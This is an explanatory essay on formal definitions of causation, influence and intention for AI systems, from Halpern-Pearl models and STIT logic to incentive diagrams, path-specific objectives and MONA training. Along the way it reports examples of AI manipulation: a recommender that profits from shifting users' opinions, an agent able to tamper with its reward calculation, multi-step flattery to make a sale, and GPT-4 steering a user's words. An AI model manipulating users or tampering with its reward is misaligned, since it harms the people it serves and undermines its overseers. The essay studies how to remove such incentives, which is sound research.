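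Showing auditors two versions of a conversation side by side should reduce the influence of irrelevant rules, as it did for the green cap. It would not remove the circularity, because the rule against causing purchases is relevant to the purchase, and relevant rules still had influence in side-by-side comparisons.

A drafter can avoid the circle by defining the forbidden conduct without the word "cause". Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act is wrong mainly from the agent's mental states, whereas their judgments of blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused the harm. People can therefore often judge an act wrong before they decide what it caused. A rule for an AI would have to name forbidden techniques instead of mental states, as the EU's AI Act does. The auditors could then check the transcript for those techniques before asking what caused the purchase.

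## What do formal models say about a cause that works through another agent's choice?

Two auditors who disagree about whether an assistant caused a purchase could turn to a formal definition of an actual cause. An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case, rather than a general tendency such as smoking causing cancer. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions. One of the most influential is by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it.

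### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The definition applies to a structural causal model, so somebody must first list the variables and write an equation for each. A variable is endogenous if the model's equations fix its value and exogenous if factors outside the model do. Under the 2015 version, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
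2. For some other value x′, and some set W of the model's other endogenous variables, the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values. W can be empty.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. It may combine several events, but no smaller combination of them meets the first two conditions.

To check condition 2, an investigator works out whether do(X = x′, W = w) would prevent the outcome, where w stands for the actual values of W. This is the but-for test if W is empty, and the but-for test with some facts held fixed if it is not. The 2001 and 2005 versions also let the investigator set the variables in W to values they never had, which produced some odd verdicts. Condition 3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts, such as a dropped cigarette and a sneeze together as the cause of a fire.

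Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a blender to a customer who will buy it only if the assistant does so.

```
Message  ->  Choice  ->  Payment
```

Each variable is 1 if its event happens and 0 if not. For this customer, Choice = Message and Payment = Choice. The assistant recommended the blender and the customer paid, so condition 1 holds. Under do(Message = 0), Choice and Payment both become 0, so condition 2 holds with W empty. The message is a single event, so condition 3 holds too. The message is therefore an actual cause of the payment and, by the same steps, of the choice. An outcome can have several causes, and the choice is also an actual cause of the payment.

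The message satisfies condition 2 even though it affects the payment through the customer's choice. A company might object that the customer decided for herself, and that the message would have made no difference if her choice had stayed the same. In the model, this means putting Choice into W and freezing it at 1, after which changing the message no longer affects the payment. But condition 2 requires only that some set W works, and the empty set does. Halpern proved that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition.

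The equations do not represent whether the choice was free, deliberate or informed. The result would be the same if Choice stood for a program's reply or the opening of a valve. Simon Kennedy caused Marco Bosque's death by this definition if Bosque would not have injected himself without the syringe Kennedy prepared, although the House of Lords held that Kennedy did not cause it.

### Two assistants urge the same act

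Suppose a customer asks two assistants, A and B, whether to lend money to a stranger. She will make the loan if at least one of them urges it, so Loan = max(A, B). Both urge it, which philosophers call a case of overdetermination. Neither assistant caused the loan under the but-for test, because she would still have made it if only the other had urged it.

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, A's urging isn't a cause by itself. If A is set to 0, B is still 1 and she still lends the money, and holding B fixed at 1 doesn't change that. The same is true of B's urging. But if both are set to 0, she keeps her money. Neither urging is a cause alone, so the combination is minimal, and the two together are a cause of the loan. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. He applies the same reasoning to a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started alone.

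A court that read "cause" strictly could therefore clear both assistants under a rule that forbade AI systems to cause such loans. The drafter would have to write "cause or be part of a cause". Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense.

The results are less satisfying when the contributions are unequal. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it took 50, each is part of a cause. But if it took 80, only company A is a cause, and company B is not even part of one. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, and he suggests handling such cases with a separate measure of blame. If persuasion adds up in a similar way, an assistant whose pressure alone could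 not have swayed the customer would not count as a cause whenever it worked alongside a stronger assistant whose pressure alone could have.

### One message forestalls another

Now suppose A's message arrives first and the customer lends the money at once. B's message arrives an hour later and would have persuaded her if she had still been undecided. Philosophers call this preemption, and their standard example is two children who throw stones at a bottle, one of whom hits it first. Under the but-for test, neither assistant caused the loan, again, although A plainly persuaded the customer and B did not.

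The equation Loan = max(A, B) can't distinguish this case from the previous one, because it doesn't record whose advice she followed. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to add variables for how the outcome came about:

```
FollowedA = A
FollowedB = B and not FollowedA
Loan      = FollowedA or FollowedB
```

In fact she followed A, so FollowedB is 0. To test A's message, the investigator freezes FollowedB at 0 and sets A to 0. She then follows nobody and there is no loan, so A's message is a cause. To test B's message, the investigator sets B to 0. She still follows A, whichever facts the investigator freezes, so B's message is neither a cause nor part of one.

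This improves on the but-for test. An assistant that talked a customer into a bad loan could not defend itself by showing that a rival would have done the same an hour later. But the investigator needs evidence of whose advice the customer followed, such as the times of the messages and the payment.

### Choices that nothing determines

So far the equations have fixed what the customer does. In the example shop, a hidden number for each customer's reluctance helped fix that choice, and the recommendation was an actual cause of 100 of the 740 purchases that followed one. But there may be no fact about what a customer would have done without the recommendation. The same difficulty arises with a language model that picks its words partly at random.

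Researchers have proposed two ways to handle undetermined responses. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, start from a list of an agent's actions and leave the environment's reactions unknown. They consider every history that fits the list and ends in the observed outcome. Within a single history, the causes are the action that brought about the outcome and any earlier actions that made this possible. An action certainly causes the outcome if it is a cause in all of those histories, and possibly causes it if it is a cause in at least one. Rostamigiv and colleagues introduced the ideas of certain and possible causes in 2024.

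Their example is a robot that sends a message from a safe place and then makes three moves. The first two moves take it to risky places, where it may become vulnerable, and the third takes it to safety. At the end it is vulnerable. The first move certainly caused this, because it either made the robot vulnerable or took it to the place from which it made the second move. The second move is only a possible cause, because the robot may already have been vulnerable. Neither the message nor the last move is a possible cause.

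This method can give strange results when a purchasing program negotiates with a supplier's program. Suppose the purchasing program opens a negotiation and then sends two price quotes, either of which might prompt a discount. The only record of the reply is the lower final price. Opening the negotiation certainly caused the discount, because the program could not have sent a quote without it. Each quote only possibly caused the discount. A rule against certain causes would therefore cover opening the negotiation but miss whichever quote prompted the discount. A rule against possible causes would cover both quotes, but also a message with a one-in-a-million chance of having worked, because the definitions don't use probabilities.

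*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) instead changes the equations so that the same causes can have more than one possible result. An outcome then depends on an event if the outcome might have been different without it. For example, suppose an illness has two treatments, each of which works only sometimes. A patient who receives one and does not recover might have recovered with the other.

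"Might" is a low standard for causation. If nothing determines what customers do, anyone who bought after a recommendation might not have bought without one. The recommendation would then be a cause of all 740 purchases rather than 100, even though every probability in the shop stays the same. Beckers plans to extend the account to probabilities, and a rule about persuasion would need that extension.

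### Beckers's rival definition

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses these equations to define an actual cause. Beckers starts from the purpose of causal claims, which in this account is to help people learn and communicate the structure of a causal model. Most other definitions start from examples that they are supposed to get right.

Under the new definition, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in either the model or a simplified version. The investigator simplifies a model by removing an arrow and letting the equation produce any result that the missing cause could have led to. An arrow can be removed only if this leaves no other route between the two variables, and if the remaining causes, at their actual values, were enough to produce what happened.

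If A's message came first, the investigator can remove the arrow from FollowedB to Loan. The loan is then certain if the customer follows A and may or may not happen otherwise. Without A's message there might have been no loan, so A's message is a cause. B's message is not a cause, because every other simplification cuts it off from the loan. If both assistants persuaded her together, removing the arrow from either one makes the other's urging a full cause. A drafter who used this definition would not need the phrase "part of a cause".

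The phrase causes another problem, which Beckers illustrates in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* with a loaded gun that nobody fires. The same problem arises with advice. Suppose an assistant gives Ben a workable plan for robbing a shop, but he decides not to rob it. Cara, who would have stayed at home if Ben had gone ahead, robs the shop using her own plan. There would have been no robbery if Ben had gone ahead without the assistant's plan, because he would have failed and Cara would have stayed at home. Changing only the advice, or only Ben's decision, would not have prevented the robbery. The Halpern–Pearl definition therefore counts the advice as part of a cause of the robbery, even though nobody used the advice. Beckers rejects this result, and the 2025 definition avoids it.

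| Case | But-for test | Halpern–Pearl (2015) | Beckers (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message prompts one choice | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Two messages, each sufficient | Neither is a cause | Each is part of a cause | Each is a cause |
| A's message forestalls B's | Neither is a cause | Only A's is a cause | Only A's is a cause |
| Nobody uses the advice, and somebody else commits the crime | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause |

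Beckers's definition gives the most sensible answers in the table, but it does not treat a voluntary choice differently from any other event either.

### Treating a choice as having no causes

A drafter who wants to keep the legal doctrine of the intervening voluntary act could try to build it into the model. The simplest way is to let factors outside the model fix the customer's choice, with no arrow from the message to the choice. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) treats an arsonist's decision this way in its model of a forest fire. Halpern and Hitchcock are not interested in his reasons, so they use a single outside variable to cover the psychological conditions that lead him to drop the match. If the customer's choice has no causes within the model, the assistant's message can't cause it or anything that follows from it.

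This is a problem when the choice is made under threat. If an assistant threatens to publish a man's private photographs and he hands over his savings, a model that gives his choice no causes implies that the assistant did not cause the payment. Hart and Honoré would disagree, because he did not act freely. The modeller could leave out the arrow only when the choice was free, but would then have to decide whether it was free before drawing the model, so the model would not help settle the question.

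The missing arrow also falsely implies that people would choose the same things whatever the assistant told them. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed otherwise. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* describes the division between exogenous and endogenous variables as subjective and partly dependent on the model's purpose. But as Halpern and Hitchcock argue, once a modeller has chosen suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations describe the effects of interventions. A modeller may leave the message out, but one who includes both the message and the choice must also include any effect that experiments find.

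### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that equations alone could not capture people's causal judgments, and added a theory of what normally happens. Later versions rank possible situations by how normal they are, where "normal" can mean typical or in keeping with a rule. To show that an event caused an outcome, an investigator has to describe a situation in which neither occurs. With the ranking, that situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

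Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the man survives. The equations have the same form as those for the two assistants who both urged the loan, since the man survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is therefore part of a cause of his survival, though most people would say it made no difference. The ranking can correct this, because he dies only in a situation that includes a poisoning, and a poisoning is not normal.

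*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies the ranking to intervening acts. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, her spill is a cause of the fire. The case is different if Bob acts out of malice, because showing that Anne's spill was a cause then means imagining that she spilled nothing and Bob maliciously threw the cigarette anyway, which is an abnormal situation. Showing that Bob's act was a cause only means imagining that Anne spilled the petrol and Bob did nothing. In Halpern and Hitchcock's graded version, Bob's act can therefore rank as the better cause.

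This works because Bob would have thrown the cigarette whatever Anne did. Persuasion is different because Bob would not have acted without the message. If an assistant talks Bob into arson, the situation that shows the assistant is a cause has no urging and no fire. That situation is more normal than what happened, so the assistant remains a cause. The assistant may even be a better cause than Bob, because the situation that shows Bob is a cause still includes the assistant's improper urging. Under Hart and Honoré's doctrine, the answer is the opposite.

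The ranking can also clear an assistant for a different reason, one unrelated to whether the customer chose freely. If shopping assistants are supposed to answer questions, silence is less normal than an answer, so an honest recommendation would not count as a cause of the purchase. This result depends on a baseline of proper conduct that the ranking introduces, so the two auditors would still disagree. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* acknowledges the worry that normality gives the modeller too much flexibility. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that legal standards and psychological research can limit that flexibility. But research on how people judge causes can't settle what an assistant ought to do.

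### Changing the variables

A modeller can also restrict the values that the message may take. To copy the comparison in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the modeller would allow only a trick and an honest recommendation. However, an honest recommendation would then be a cause of the purchase if the customer would have seen through the trick and walked out. A rule would therefore have to apply the test only to dishonest messages.

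A more promising change is to add variables for what happens between the message and the choice. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells the customer that the blender has a five-year guarantee and falsely tells her that it is the last one in stock. The modeller adds a variable for each belief, then freezes the customer's belief about the guarantee and removes the message, so that only the false belief disappears. If she would no longer have bought the blender, the message caused the purchase through the lie. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the same technique. In its example, gender affects loan repayment through both salary and reliability, and freezing one isolates the effect through the other.

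This is closer to what lawyers want from the idea of a voluntary act, because it separates influence through lies or fear from influence through accurate information. Threats are no longer left out, since the modeller can include a variable for fear. The drafter still has to say which paths are forbidden, and investigators need evidence about what the customer believed.

Adding variables can also change a verdict in ways that are harder to defend. Suppose a modeller adds a variable, OnlyB, to the overdetermined loan case. OnlyB is 1 if B urged the loan and A did not, and the equation becomes Loan = A or OnlyB. The loan still happens in the same circumstances. But OnlyB is actually 0, and if the investigator freezes it there, removing A's urging prevents the loan. A's urging is now a full cause, and B's is not part of any cause. Halpern makes the same change to the forest fire example and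 considers the new verdict a virtue of the definition, because the added variable shows that the modeller cares whether one particular cause was at work, but in a dispute between two companies, each would want to choose that variable.

### What one agent can guarantee about another

Logicians who study agency often start from what an agent can guarantee rather than what caused an outcome. Their best-known system is STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that". Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, explain that a group sees to something if it is true "regardless of what the other agents choose". A customer who buys a blender sees to it that she owns one, if nobody else can block the sale. An assistant that recommends the blender does not see to it that she buys it, because she can refuse.

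When two agents choose at the same time, neither can guarantee the other's choice unless the result was already inevitable. This follows from a standard assumption of STIT logic, that agents choose independently, so any option open to one can occur together with any option open to the other. Suppose the assistant sees to it that the customer sees to a purchase. Then every option she could take alongside the assistant's choice would guarantee a purchase. By independence, those are all the options she has, so she was going to buy the blender whatever either of them did.

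If the assistant acts first, it can guarantee her choice only by leaving her no alternative, for instance by blocking every other option on the screen. A threat still leaves her an alternative, because she can defy it and accept the consequences. A rule that forbade AI systems to see to it that other agents act would therefore permit blackmail as well as persuasion, and would be narrower even than Hart and Honoré's doctrine.

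### Influence through rational choice

Lorini and Sartor extended STIT logic to social influence by adding operators for what one agent's choices imply about another's rational choices. On their approach, one agent influences another to do something by ensuring that all of the second agent's rational choices lead to it. The second agent can still choose otherwise, but doing so would be irrational.

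Suppose Ann and Ben are buying fruit from a stall that sells apples, pears and bananas. Ben wants one kind of fruit, and he prefers apples to pears and pears to bananas. If Ann goes first and buys all the apples, his only rational choice is to buy pears. She has influenced him to buy pears, but she has not seen to it that he does, because he could still buy bananas. She could also have influenced him by offering him enough money to choose pears instead of apples. If he liked pears and bananas equally, buying the apples would not have influenced him to buy pears, because bananas would also have been a rational choice.

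A rule based on this idea would also need to consider what Ann could have done instead. If Ben had always liked pears best, every rational choice would have led to pears whatever she did, and it would be odd to say that she had influenced him. The drafter could require that Ann had another option under which Ben could rationally have bought something else, but this again means choosing a baseline.

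Unlike the bare logic of "seeing to it that", this definition covers threats, since a serious threat can make refusal irrational. It also covers bribes, discounts and accurate advice. If a purchasing program truthfully quotes a rival's lower price, and the supplier's program then has no rational choice except to match it, the purchasing program has influenced the supplier's program. The definition doesn't distinguish this from blackmail, so a rule would still need a list of forbidden means. The definition also doesn't require the influenced agent to act as intended. If Ben irrationally buys bananas, he has still been influenced to buy pears, because all his rational choices led to pears. The rule would resemble the crime of solicitation, which doesn't require the solicited act to occur.

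The requirement that every rational choice lead to the act excludes most measurable persuasion. If buying and not buying were both rational for a customer before and after a shopping assistant's recommendation, the assistant did not influence her in this sense, however much more likely she became to buy. The same is true of the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment, because many people who used it still chose a book that wasn't sponsored. A modeller could give each person fixed preferences, so that the chatbot left some of them with only one rational choice, but nobody could tell from the results which people those were. If the drafter replaced "every rational choice" with "a greater probability", they would have to specify how large an increase the rule forbids.

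Influence that changes preferences causes a different problem, because what is rational for Ben depends on what he wants. Suppose an assistant spends weeks giving him a taste for bananas, and he then buys them. Bananas are the only rational choice under his new preferences, so the assistant has influenced him, but under his old preferences the choice is irrational and the definition doesn't apply. The new preferences seem the natural ones to use, since they explain what he bought, but then a cookery course that taught him to enjoy bananas would also count as influence.

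The definition is weakest where the assistant gets people to choose badly. Many of the manipulative techniques that the European Commission describes exploit biases, so they can lead people to make choices that are irrational even by their own standards. Suppose a false countdown panics Ben into buying bananas when he could easily have had apples. Apples were still his rational choice, so by this definition the assistant did not influence him to buy bananas. A drafter could cover this case by replacing "rational" with a prediction of what Ben would actually choose under pressure, but that would require a model of how he makes decisions.

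## Can an agent be trained to have no motive for changing others' behaviour?

Every test so far is based on how a message affected the person or program that received it. A developer can instead change what the acting agent is rewarded for. If training never rewards a shopping assistant for sales, the assistant has no reason to push customers into buying, although its answers will still affect what they buy. A rule of this kind forbids an AI system from using other people's behaviour as a means to its goals, but allows influence that is a by-product of something else.

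An assistant could talk to people without breaking a rule against having a motive to change others' behaviour, but it could not do so under a total ban on influence. The developer would still need to define such a motive precisely and find a way to train an agent without it.

### What it means to intend an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed whatever it did. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

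The formal version uses a structural causal model with two additions, a decision for the agent to make and a utility that it tries to maximise. A "setting" is one complete assignment of values to the background circumstances. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y, each paired with the settings in which the agent intends it, and the present setting is one of them.
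2. Some alternative policy π′ would be at least as good as π if the outcomes in Y were certain, in those settings, to turn out as they do under π.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would make π′ as good.

In symbols, condition 2 is

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Condition 3 keeps side effects such as Alice's car out of Y.

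In the example shop, suppose an assistant earns one point for each purchase and knows the shop's probabilities. During a sale, it earns an average of 0.8 points per visit by recommending the product and 0.7 by staying silent. The difference comes from customers whose hidden reluctance lies between 0.7 and 0.8. If these customers were certain to buy either way, the assistant would also earn 0.8 by staying silent, and no smaller group would close the gap. The assistant therefore intentionally causes these customers' purchases. They are the same one in eight purchases that would not have happened without its recommendation.

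Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model of the world its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, under Halpern's definition. The reverse is false, since Bob caused the loss of the car without intending it.

Their proof uses the but-for test, so the definition of intention has one of the same gaps. Suppose two assistants each earn a point if a customer lends money to a stranger, and each knows that the other will urge her to do it. If urging from one assistant is enough to persuade her, neither gains anything by urging her too, so under the definition neither intentionally causes the loan, even if both urge it.

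The definition also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good service. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender earns a point whenever a user watches something. It can show users videos they like or addictive ones, and either choice always gets them to watch. Under the definition, it intentionally causes people to watch when it shows addictive videos and, by the same reasoning, when it shows videos they like. A ban on intentionally causing people to act would therefore cover an honest salesman who works on commission.

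### Testing for intention

Investigators can rarely inspect an AI system's goals or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test. An investigator fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes its policy. If the policy changes, the system intended the outcome.

This test agrees with the original definition under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it adopts a best possible policy after every intervention in its environment. It must also prefer its policy to the alternative only when its policy earns strictly more. Real systems meet these assumptions at best approximately. A system that does not fully meet them might change its behaviour because the intervention confused it, and the test would still count this as intention.

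The paper applies the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent had trained with the coin in many different places. It stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so it did intend to get the coin. The first agent shows that a designer's reward can be a poor guide to what a learned policy pursues.

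The same team also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana first, GPT-4 agreed and stopped hinting. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By the behavioural test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first. Even if developers remove a motive in training, an instruction may therefore give the agent a motive again.

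In another conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it complied. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that naming it changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harm. These were single conversations, and the researchers themselves judged whether GPT-4's replies had changed in meaning. The definition also requires only that the outcome be fixed, whereas telling a model that something has happened gives it new information.

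*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses a more controlled comparison between two versions of a task. The agent is allowed to take a particular action in both versions, but the action helps with the task in only one. If the agent takes the action more often in that version, it is probably because the action is useful there.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how to define intention for AI systems as an open problem. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition by R.A. Duff, under which people intend a result if they want it, believe that an act might bring it about and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't require planning, so an agent that has merely learned which actions earn reward might satisfy it, though the paper acknowledges this may stretch the word "belief" too far. *Ethical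 Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition by Ward and colleagues but applies it to the algorithm's design. An outcome is then intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure, which an investigator can examine without deciding what the trained system wants.

### Incentives as a property of the task

A developer who wants to examine the design needs a way to find motives in a task before training begins. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide one, called an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable if influencing the variable is a way to gain reward. They draw each task as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph that marks the agent's decision and its reward. One of their examples is a recommender that earns reward for clicks:

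```
Posts  ->  User's opinions  ->  Clicks (reward)
  |                                ^
  |                                |
  +--------------------------------+
```

Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing their opinions. To test for an incentive on opinions, an analyst imagines that opinions develop as they would after some other choice of posts, while everything else responds to the posts actually chosen. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some decision d gives

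E[reward, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[reward].

Suppose a recommender's best policy is to show users an inflammatory post, which 60% of them click on. If their opinions had instead developed as they would after a calm post, only 50% would click on the inflammatory post. The click rates differ, so the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions.

The developer can find the danger without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever the probabilities, a task can contain an instrumental control incentive on X only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. If there is such a path, some probabilities would create an incentive, but the actual ones may not. Ward and colleagues later proved that the same graph test applies to intention.

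The test is hard to pass for a rule about other agents' behaviour, because a path runs through the customer's behaviour whenever the reward depends on what she does, such as buying a blender or giving the assistant five stars. The developer has to remove the path by changing the reward. For example, the developer could reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of what the user liked at the outset. The recommender would still gain by finding posts that suit her, but not by changing her opinions. This works only if the model predicts what she would have clicked on at the outset, so its training data must not include the effects of earlier posts on her opinions.

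The graph test has limits that the 2021 paper acknowledges. It requires the developer to know how the variables affect one another, and it doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It also ignores side effects. A policy may change people's opinions in the same way every time, but there is no incentive to do so if opinions don't affect the reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it shows what a task encourages but doesn't measure whether an agent's behaviour responds to that incentive.

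### Ignoring the delicate parts of the world

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this kind of redesign into a general method. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. People's political beliefs are an example. A designer may be unable to rank beliefs, or may think it wrong to try. In other cases the designer knows what to reward but cannot enforce it. For example, an agent that can tamper with the program that calculates its reward can also remove the penalty for tampering.

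Their solution is to train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal paths. Effects that pass through the delicate parts don't count. Up to a constant, the value of an action a is

value of a = reward under a and π, with Z fixed as it would be under ā.

Z stands for the delicate parts, ā is a default action, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. To score a message to a customer, the trainer first works out how her tastes would have developed after the default action, then calculates the reward the message would bring if her tastes developed that way while everything else responded to the message. Since no message can change the tastes used in the calculation, the agent gains nothing by trying to change the customer's tastes.

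The agent is indifferent to its own effect on her tastes. It does not try to keep them constant, and it gets no penalty if they change.

To apply this method to a rule against changing behaviour, a drafter would have to choose the delicate parts carefully. If an assistant is rewarded only for purchases, and the delicate part is the customer's decision to buy, every answer earns the same reward and the assistant learns nothing from training. If the delicate part is her beliefs, the assistant gains nothing by lying to her, but it also gains nothing by truthfully telling her about a guarantee. The drafter could make only false beliefs delicate, but would then again have to specify which kinds of influence are forbidden.

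The trainer also has to estimate how the delicate parts would have evolved. The 2022 paper offers three methods:

| Method | How the trainer estimates Z | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates what would happen under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Applies a rule for how the delicate parts tend to change | Knowledge of their natural development |
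| Fixed state | Assumes that they stay as they are now | A record of their current state, and little natural change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as rules of thumb. Under all three, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive would return. The wider dispute over baselines also applies to the choice of default conduct, but any choice that meets this condition removes the incentive.

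### The agent and the ice cream

The paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing beside a river blocks the short route. The agent can take the long route, try the short one or push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Earns 1 and finishes | Earns 1 and finishes |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and finishes |
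| Barge | Earns 0; the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and takes the short way, earning 10. To train the constrained agent, the designer treats the person's position as delicate and uses the fixed-state method. While the person is on the path, the calculation assumes he stays there whatever the agent does. Pushing him and then taking the short way is therefore worth 0, while the long way is worth 1, so the agent takes the long way.

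If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the calculation starts from his new position. The short way is now worth 10, so the agent takes it. The agent responds to where he is but never moves him to get past.

In this simple case a designer could just penalise barging. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's conduct would score −1 and the constrained agent's would score 1. The constrained agent gets the better score without anyone having to specify a penalty, which is useful when nobody knows what the right penalty is.

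Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes barged the person into the river by accident. When that happened, it took the short way. On average it earned 1.43 under the ordinary reward and 0.9 once the penalty was included. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, since the person is already in the river. It is less attractive in a shopping assistant, which would have no motive to confuse a customer further after confusing her by accident, but could still profit from her confusion.

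### A recommender that changes tastes

A second experiment used other researchers' simulation, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, recommenders choose articles for a sample of users and earn a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. Users are also assumed to become more interested in whatever type of article they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst, so over time a recommender can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable.

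Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but allowed recommenders to influence loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning it through good service. When deciding which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if tastes had developed without its influence. For the policy baseline, they simulated the tastes that random recommendations would have produced. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's favourite type became slightly more popular at every step. For the fixed state, they used the users' original tastes.

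Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three methods slowed the drift in tastes, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier method, which kept moving recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

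None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed the simulated users' tastes, because they came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed them faster, even without a motive to do so, because it showed users the same kinds of article more often. The experiment therefore shows that removing the incentive can reduce influence but leave much of it in place. It can't show how much would remain with real users, because the researchers chose how quickly the simulated users' tastes responded.

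### What the method requires of the world

The drift in this simulation shows why the 2022 paper also requires a third condition, stability. A part of the world is stable if actions that don't aim to change it are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but withstands random fumbling. Removing the incentive to change something makes an agent safe only if that thing is stable.

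Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face persuasion from many directions. But the articles that most interest a particular user might also be the ones that radicalise him. A recommender with no incentive to change his politics would then radicalise him just by showing him what interests him most. One such example is enough to prove a system unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove one stable.

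Another difficulty is that experiments cannot in general identify the quantity in the formula, except for effects that take a single step. Suppose a good answer today brings a customer back tomorrow. Her return leads to sales, which the objective should count, but it also exposes her to recommendations that change her tastes, an effect the objective should ignore. To score today's answer, the trainer needs to know what she would buy if she returned but had the tastes she would have had by staying away. No experiment can show this, because returning also exposes her to the recommendations.

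In a simulation, an agent can be trained to have no motive for changing others' behaviour, because the trainer can run the simulation with and without the agent's action and combine the results. Outside a simulation, the trainer has to make assumptions about how others would have behaved without the action, or accept an approximation. Even a poor approximation removes the incentive if it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it may assign the wrong values to actions and so produce a worse assistant.

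The trainer must also draw the causal graph, observe elusive things such as beliefs, and decide which of them are delicate. The 2022 paper describes that last choice as a complicated ethical decision.

### Short-sighted training

Farquhar later worked with a different team at Google DeepMind on a method that avoids most of these estimates. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reward an agent for each step separately, so that it gains nothing at one step from what happens at later ones. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent is short-sighted, but an overseer looks ahead and scores each action by how useful it seems likely to be. At step i the agent maximises

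immediate reward + overseer's approval of the action.

The team used the graph test to compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise its total reward over all steps. An ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world at the current step and every later one. An agent trained with MONA has that incentive only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A shopping assistant trained this way would gain nothing by flattering a customer in its first message to make a sale in its fifth.

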